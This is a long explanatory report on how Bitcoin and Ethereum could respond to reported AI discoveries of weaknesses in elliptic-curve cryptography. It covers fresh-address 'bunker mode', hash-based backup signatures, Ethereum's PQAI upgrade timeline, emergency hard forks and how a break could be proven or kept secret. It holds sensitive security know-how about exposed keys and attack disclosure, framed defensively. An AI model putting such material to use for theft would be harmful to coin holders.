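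"Worthless" may be too strong, though, at least for a slow attack. A thief who took one 50-coin lot a week would add little to the market, because miners already earn about 3,150 new coins a week. Panic would do more harm than the sales, but its size would depend on how many coins people thought were at risk, and bunker mode reduces that number. An exchange that hides its keys also protects other holders from a sudden sale of its reserves. The objection is much stronger for a fast attack, which could let thieves take several million coins within weeks and make every payment dangerous.

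Qureshi is also right that an economy cannot run in bunker mode. Drake conceded this when he wrote that leaving it safely would require "post-AI cryptography", which neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum yet accepts for ordinary payments.

### A backup signature

Qureshi proposed a "cryptographic recovery mode" instead. Each owner would register in advance a second way of signing that relies only on hash functions, and the network would switch to it if ECDSA were broken.

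In the simplest hash-based signature scheme, the owner prepares to sign a single yes or no by picking two secret numbers and publishing their hashes. The owner later reveals the first number to sign yes or the second to sign no. Anyone can check that the revealed number matches its published hash, but only the owner could have produced it. To sign a 256-bit fingerprint, the owner prepares 256 such pairs and reveals one secret from each. At 32 bytes per secret, the signature takes up 8,192 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. The pairs are also safe to use only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets. Neither drawback matters much for a backup that the owner may never need and would use only to move the coins somewhere safe. More elaborate versions allow many signatures.

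To register, an owner would publish a short hash of the backup public key and sign it with ECDSA. The owner wouldn't have to move the coins and could keep paying with ordinary signatures. If somebody broke ECDSA, the network would also require the backup key, so a thief who had computed the ECDSA private key still couldn't spend the coins.

The plan has an advantage over bunker mode for people who use their money, since they could keep one address and still make payments after a break. It could also cover Ethereum accounts that are hard to empty. But it asks for much more, and most of that has to happen before a break:

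- Developers must write and test the new rules, and the people who run each network must agree to adopt them.
- Wallets, exchanges and makers of signing devices must support the backup key, and owners must keep it as safe as the first.
- Owners must register early. Once a thief can forge ECDSA signatures, the network can't tell the owner's registration from the thief's.
- Somebody must decide when to switch. If the network switches on a false alarm, it locks out everyone who hasn't registered, and if it waits for proof, a careful thief may have weeks to steal unnoticed.

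On Bitcoin, if the owner signs the registration with the key to a fresh address, the signature reveals the public key that bunker mode was supposed to hide. The owner could avoid this by moving the coins to another fresh address at the same time and registering the backup for that address.

The proposal doesn't fully answer Qureshi's own objection either, because Satoshi will probably never register a backup key. The network would have to either freeze all unregistered coins, including Satoshi's, or let thieves take and sell them. Freezing them would protect the price, but it would also confiscate coins from people whose only fault was not hearing about the change.

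The two proposals are compatible. A custodian can move to fresh addresses this month on its own, while a recovery mode needs a whole network to agree. Qureshi's plan is the better protection if the networks have time to adopt it, and bunker mode covers some of the risk until they do.

### Is it worth it?

A custodian that follows Drake's advice spends some staff time and fees and takes a small risk of a blunder. It ends up with better habits even if he is wrong, and it may save all its holdings if he is right. The balance of risks is quite different for a small holder, as some invented numbers show.

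Suppose a custodian has 10,000 bitcoin, worth about $460 million in early December, at one reused address. With professional checks, its chance of losing them in a migration might be one in 10,000, an average loss of $46,000. Suppose also that, if a practical attack arrives before Bitcoin replaces ECDSA, a thief has an even chance of emptying this address first. Moving the coins is then worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above one in 5,000. Lindell might well put the chance lower, but few people could be confident that it is lower since Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

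Now suppose someone has half a bitcoin, worth $23,000, and a one in 100 chance of losing it through a serious mistake or a fake migration service. Moving the coins would lose them $230 on average. If thieves would reach this address in only one case in 1,000 before the network reacted, leaving the coins where they are would lose $23 on average, even if a break were certain. On these numbers, the small holder should not move the coins. The answer changes if attacks become cheap enough for thieves to work through millions of addresses, or if the owner is unusually careful.

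The same person can still get most of the benefit at no extra risk by switching to a fresh address the next time they have to make a payment anyway. Many Bitcoin wallets already send the change from a payment to a fresh address automatically.

An owner can take the precaution without believing Drake. Binance's co-chief executive called the fears behind bitcoin's December fall "unfounded", but the company still moved $15 billion to fresh addresses.

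## Could blockchains replace elliptic curves in time, and would they be warned?

Fresh addresses protect coins only until the owner spends them, so both networks will eventually need signatures that don't depend on elliptic curves. Ethereum's developers call their plan PQAI, for "post-quantum" and "post-AI". Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that in November the Ethereum Foundation made this work its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team.

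### What PQAI would replace

PQAI would remove elliptic curves from three parts of Ethereum. EconoTimes lists the replacements as Drake described them.

| Part | What it does now | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Lets an owner authorise a payment | Hash-based signatures |
| BLS | Merges thousands of validators' votes into one short signature | Hash-based signatures, with one proof covering many of them |
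| KZG commitments | Tie a 48-byte curve point to a large batch of data, so that others can check samples of it | Hash-based commitments |

The new signature scheme, leanSPHINCS, builds on one-time signatures like those in Qureshi's backup plan. To sign many times, an owner prepares a huge number of one-time keys, hashes their public halves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which is the public key. Each signature contains a one-time signature and the few hashes that connect it to the public key. In SPHINCS-family schemes, the wallet picks at random from so many keys that it doesn't need to remember which ones it has used.

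These signatures are long. NIST's own hash-based standard, SLH-DSA, gives an idea of the sizes, in bytes.

| Scheme | Based on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Elliptic curves | 33 | 64 |
| Falcon-512 | Structured lattices | 897 | 666 |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA, shortest signatures | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

At SLH-DSA's size, the signatures for a block of 200 payments would take about 1.6 million bytes instead of 13,000. The problem would be bigger for validators, whose BLS signatures anyone can add together to make one. Hash-based signatures lack the structure that makes this possible. If a million validators each sent a 7,856-byte signature every six and a half minutes, every node would have to receive about 20 million bytes a second.

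The developers' answer is to send a proof in place of the signatures. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) describes leanVM, which checks many signatures and produces one compact proof that they are all valid. The proof relies only on hash functions. Proofs of this type usually take up tens or hundreds of thousands of bytes, compared with a few hundred for one based on BN254, but the network needs only one for a whole batch. A draft called EIP-8288 would do the same for payments, with one proof per block. However, producing proofs takes powerful hardware, and according to the leanVM draft, a few well-equipped operators could end up producing most of them. These operators couldn't forge votes, because anyone can check a proof, but they might be able to delay or leave out other people's votes.

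The third replacement concerns the large batches of data that networks built on Ethereum post to it. The publisher of a batch adds redundant data, so that any half of the pieces is enough to reconstruct the rest, and each node requests a few pieces at random. If the publisher has withheld more than half, a node that requests 20 pieces has less than a one in a million chance of receiving them all. KZG commitments let the node check that the pieces are genuine, but their security depends on the elliptic curve BLS12-381. A hash-based version would use one hash covering all the pieces and a separate proof that the redundant ones are correct.

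Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that researchers have picked a single hash function for the whole upgrade, one that Ethereum already uses. According to the 新浪网 summary of Drake's December interview, it is Keccak. A rival called Poseidon makes proofs faster to produce, but it relies on simple algebra to do so, the kind of structure Drake wants to avoid.

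Ethereum already uses Keccak for addresses and account records, so a serious break of it would be a disaster with or without PQAI. Removing the curves and relying on Keccak for everything would leave one point of failure instead of several. CIRG instead encourages users of the current NIST standards to combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. On a blockchain, a second scheme would make signatures longer still and add more code that could contain bugs.

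Drake also wants formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that software meets its specification. He reportedly hopes to reduce the code that people must check by hand to a few hundred lines per component. This would protect against bugs like those in CIRCL, but a verified program can still implement a hash function that somebody later breaks.

### Why Buterin prefers hashes to lattices

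A key and signature in Falcon, which is lattice-based, are together about a fifth the size of their equivalents in the hash-based SLH-DSA, so lattices are the obvious alternative to hashes. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026) reports that Buterin backed hashes in an October discussion but left room for lattices later. He expects lattice security to take "serious hits" within two years.

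Vitalik Buterin thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026). He thinks AI may find constructions that people would miss, because it can track more variables and structures at once, but that the overhead of such complicated methods may cancel the gain. Some systems would then need longer keys and run more slowly. He expects one period of disruption, after which cryptography settles at a tougher standard.

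Even this milder forecast is a good reason to choose hashes for a blockchain. A website can switch to longer keys with a software update, while Ethereum needs thousands of independent operators to adopt new rules together. If lattice keys had to grow twice in five years, Ethereum's developers would have to repeat much of that work. Anthropic's November attack on structured lattices is the kind Buterin predicted, though it is so far only theoretical.

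*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies urged everyone on 2 December to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards. Ethereum's choice need not contradict this advice, because blockchains mostly need signatures and can avoid lattices more easily than websites can. Websites also have to agree on secret keys with strangers, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that with hash functions alone.

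### When Ethereum could be ready

Two years ago Drake expected Ethereum to finish replacing elliptic curves in 2029 or 2030, and he wanted to combine the change with other ambitious ones. According to 新浪网, he now wants to postpone all unrelated changes. Ethereum's developers name upgrades after stars in alphabetical order. In recent weeks the plan has reportedly moved from the M-star upgrade to the earlier I-star (I*), which Drake expects in mid-2028. EconoTimes also gives I* as the target but doesn't give a date.

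On 12 November Ethlabs, a group that works on Ethereum, proposed a faster plan, called pqai27, to finish in 2027. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026) reports that Ethlabs would free up developers by removing "quick slots", a plan for more frequent blocks, from Hegotá, the upgrade before I*. Ethlabs also wants to reconsider FOCIL, which would let validators force a block to include payments that its builder tried to censor. FOCIL is already scheduled for Hegotá, and Drake reportedly accepts that it may have to wait. Delaying it would prolong a censorship risk that already exists in order to speed up PQAI, which guards against an attack that may not exist.

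The plan was far from finished when Ethlabs made its proposal. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026) reports that on 17 November the draft listed its reference implementation, the model program that other teams copy, as "TBD". The draft also left out leanPCS, a technique that could have helped with the extra data. Ethereum runs on five independent programs, which must all follow the new rules identically. The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 changed much less than PQAI would, yet it arrived about a month late after failures on two test networks.

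After the upgrade, every account holder will still have to switch to the new signatures. Applications also have their own cryptography, and some contracts have rules that nobody can change. Besides Tornado Cash, two other privacy services, RAILGUN and Privacy Pools, are listed as needing checks.

The most urgent part of Ethereum to replace may be BLS12-381, the curve used by validators, which ordinary users never see. On 6 December Buterin described it as "maybe within nation-state reach", though Halvorsen notes that he based this on unverified rumours. If it is within reach, the curve would be near 80 bits on Drake's scale, far below the public estimate of 120.

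### Bitcoin has less to replace

Bitcoin's developers have to replace only the signatures that authorise payments, because Bitcoin has no validators voting with BLS signatures and no KZG commitments. Drake reportedly expects them to finish in late 2028 or early 2029, using a hash-based proposal that the community is discussing. He also thinks it would be suicidal for Bitcoin to go five years without upgrading.

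The best-known proposal, BIP-360, was still a draft on 24 October, according to Stone. As written early this year, it would create an address type similar to Taproot but without the exposed key. Bitcoin would need a further change to accept post-quantum signatures.

Past upgrades suggest that Drake's date is possible but optimistic. SegWit took about 20 months from its public presentation in December 2015 to its activation, after a bitter dispute. Taproot took nearly four years. The end of 2028 is about 24 months away, and this time users have to accept much larger signatures. A Bitcoin block can hold at most about four million bytes, enough for only 509 of the shortest SLH-DSA signatures, while a block today carries a few thousand payments. Shorter hash-based signatures exist, but each key can safely sign fewer times. Larger blocks would help, but arguments over block size split the community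 in 2017.

Moving the coins would also take time. Bitcoin's ledger contains roughly 170 million separate unspent sums. Spending one takes up about 70 bytes, and each block has room for about a million bytes of ordinary transaction data. Even if people made no other payments, moving all the sums would take nearly 12 weeks.

On 3 December a Bitcoin security consortium whose backers include BlackRock and Coinbase said its nine member companies would spend $15 million on research over three years. According to bloomingbit's *Bitcoin Security Alliance Urges US to Share AI Cryptanalysis Findings* (2026), the companies will continue to support work on hash-based signatures. The spending averages $5 million a year, to protect coins worth more than $900 billion. But money may not be the main obstacle, since Bitcoin has no foundation or company that can set a deadline for everyone else.

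### If the break comes first

Drake's worst case was a break within months of October 2026, and neither network plans to finish replacing elliptic curves within a year of that date. If that worst case happens, they will have to rely on bunker mode and emergency measures.

*How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (Buterin, 2024) outlines how Ethereum could respond to such an emergency. Developers would undo every block since the first large-scale theft and disable ordinary ECDSA payments. Most wallets derive each private key by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, usually stored as a list of words. A thief who computes the private key from the public one still can't work backwards to the seed. The owner could therefore prove ownership by publishing a hash-based proof that they know the seed, without revealing it, and switch the account to a new type of signature.

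Buterin wrote the plan for quantum computers, but it would work equally well after a classical break. It requires new wallet software, but owners don't have to do anything in advance, which is a big advantage over registering a backup key. The plan wouldn't help many custodians, because they split a key among several machines that never held a common seed and so couldn't produce the proof. Undoing blocks would also cancel honest payments, and a shop that had already handed over the goods would lose the money. A thief could make this worse by stealing slowly, because the longer people take to notice, the more honest payments they would have to undo.

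### How to prove a break without publishing it

Blockchain networks would be in a better position if whoever found a fast classical attack warned them. Drake reportedly suggested in December that the finder should publish a zero-knowledge proof of the attack, which would warn the public without revealing the method to thieves.

Someone with a practical attack on secp256k1 could prove it in an even simpler way. People could agree to hash tomorrow's newspaper headline and use the result as the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. Only about half of possible x-coordinates belong to a point, so they might need a few tries. Nobody would know the point's private key, because nobody chose one. The person with the attack could then publish a valid signature for that point on a message agreed in advance. Anyone could check the signature, and it would reveal nothing about the method.

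An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps is harder to announce, because nobody can run it. The finder could prove in zero knowledge that a secret program breaks small curves within a certain number of steps, but the public would have to trust the extrapolation to 256 bits. The proof software can also be faulty, as the Google team's was in March.

A convincing proof that ECDSA is breakable would also encourage others to look for an attack. A researcher had to push Mythos Preview to attack AES seriously, but nobody would need that push to attack elliptic curves after such a proof. Every AI company, intelligence agency and criminal with a good model would know that the search was worth paying for.

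Anthropic and OpenAI included no proof of this kind in their joint statement of 5 December, so outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are.

### Are nine months enough?

EconoTimes and 新浪网 both report Drake's estimate that open-weight models trail unreleased ones by about nine months. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to run, without the safeguards a company would impose. Drake expects that if an unreleased model finds an attack today, the public will have about nine months before a freely available model can find it too.

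The New York Times' sources say Anthropic found the elliptic-curve weakness in October. If we assume that the weakness affects secp256k1, a nine-month period starting in mid-October would end in mid-July 2027.

| Plan | Latest target date | Months after October 2026 | Months too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | June 2027 | 8 | None |
| Ethereum, under pqai27 | December 2027 | 14 | 5 |
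| Ethereum, at I* | Mid-2028 | 20 | 11 |
| Bitcoin, according to Drake | Early 2029 | About 28 | About 19 |

Nine months would be enough for the companies but not for either blockchain. The public also got less than nine months' notice. The finders' head start began in October, but they didn't confirm the weaknesses until December, which leaves about seven months.

The first rival to catch up may not use an open model. OpenAI reportedly reproduced most of Anthropic's finding about a month later. Other companies and governments have strong private models, and someone could steal a model or leak the method. Nine months is therefore a better estimate of when everybody could have the attack than of when a second group could.

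An open model that could find the attack might still need a lot of computing power to do so, and running the attack could take far more. If the attack left secp256k1 with 85 bits of security, as Drake guesses, a thief who knew the method still wouldn't have enough computing power to use it, and the networks would have time to respond until somebody improved the attack. Nine months would also be ample for moving exposed coins to fresh addresses and preparing Buterin's emergency plan. Drake's estimate is therefore a much more practical deadline for these stopgaps than for replacing elliptic curves.

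### The lattice papers as a rehearsal

Anthropic's lattice papers are an example of how a warning spreads, though nobody could have used the unpublished results to steal anything. Anthropic sent the results to several members of CIRG on 16 November and published them on 30 November. It also showed drafts to the US government, according to Chowdhary.

CIRG is a group of 21 cryptographers formed to review possible breaks. *Cryptographers Form Review Group Amid AI Encryption Rumors* (Brooks, 2026) reported on the morning of 30 November that there was no evidence that AI had broken Bitcoin or RSA. By then the crypto world had been speculating for days. Drake reportedly said that within two weeks people on social media had turned the story into one about a proof that P equals NP.

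Some details of the attack leaked before the papers came out. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Scott Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono recovered the title by using AI models to guess plausible wordings until one produced the same hash. Hashing a title doesn't hide it if AI can guess the wording. The long, technical title revealed that the attack was quantum, roughly how fast it was and which lattices it affected. If the attack had been on ECDSA, a rival could have learned where to start from a title that informative.

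The other details come only from the 新浪网 summary of Drake's interview. He reportedly said that CIRG had used a Slack group to circulate 26 papers to participants in a meeting at MIT, and that four remained after polishing and formal checking. Anthropic had planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November but postponed until Friday because of Thanksgiving, then until Monday. Drake saw no sign that anyone had caused the panic deliberately. For later work with OpenAI, he said, the group switched from Slack to the encrypted messenger Signal and limited access to about four outsiders.

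Four people are more likely than a whole conference to keep a secret, but less likely to catch a mistake. CIRG has asked the companies to share their findings more widely, but has no power to make them do so. It also recommends that engineers design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly, and that NIST standardise a wider range of alternatives. Users of such systems could respond to a warning without knowing exactly what had failed.

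### Hints and rumours

On 3 December Buterin complained about "vagueposting", or hinting at a discovery online without saying what it is. Such hints did harm that week. The consortium said bitcoin's price had fallen about 15% in 24 hours, briefly reaching $51,000, as worries about its security spread. Owners can't tell from a hint which coins to move, and anyone who knows the discovery behind it can bet on the price.

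Vague official statements cause similar confusion. Chowdhary wrote on 3 December that the lattice papers had contributed to the government's warning the day before. Two days later, the companies' joint statement showed that the warning was about other discoveries. The Rupture Brief says Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American notices of 2 December, which differed on how serious the threat was.

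Being specific also carries a risk, since naming a curve shows attackers where to look. Buterin's statement about BLS12-381 was a reasonable compromise. It relied on rumour, but it was more useful than a hint because he named the curve, gave a rough idea of the danger and connected it to a change in Ethereum's plans.

### Could a government keep a break secret?

According to 新浪网, Drake also discussed in the interview the possibility that a government would order a company to keep a break of ECDSA secret and use it to take an adversary's funds. He reportedly described Anthropic as increasingly like a defence contractor. He said the NSA has both an offensive side and a defensive side with a duty to inform the public, but that the agency is short of staff and slow to react. His answer for now is to talk directly to the heads of the AI companies.

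No public evidence shows that any government has given such an order. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether the American officials they consulted about their disclosure asked them to leave anything out.

Governments have kept attacks secret before. In 1974 IBM researchers designing the cipher DES discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that the NSA already knew. They strengthened DES against it but kept the attack secret at the agency's request, and the public learned of it only when academics rediscovered it around 1990. Users of DES benefited from the secret, but designers of other ciphers had no warning for about 16 years. The NSA also used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and reportedly told the company only after someone stole the tool that exploited it. Criminals then used that tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017. American policy now favours disclosing software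 flaws but allows exceptions for intelligence work, so Drake's "duty" to inform the public may be weaker than it sounds.

This time the NSA has publicly urged operators to upgrade immediately, and an agency hoping to exploit the weakness quietly would have reason not to do that. Keeping an attack secret is also less valuable if rivals can find it within months. In the joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the NSA could warn the operators of government systems without mentioning secp256k1, which those systems don't normally use.

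Bitcoin's developers seem the least likely to get an early warning. Halvorsen reports that nine of them said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. The consortium asked the government and the companies to share any relevant findings with Bitcoin's researchers and developers. Drake, by contrast, says he can call the people who run the AI companies. If secp256k1 is among the affected curves, the developers who would have to replace it in Bitcoin had still not heard about it several weeks after Anthropic's reported discovery.
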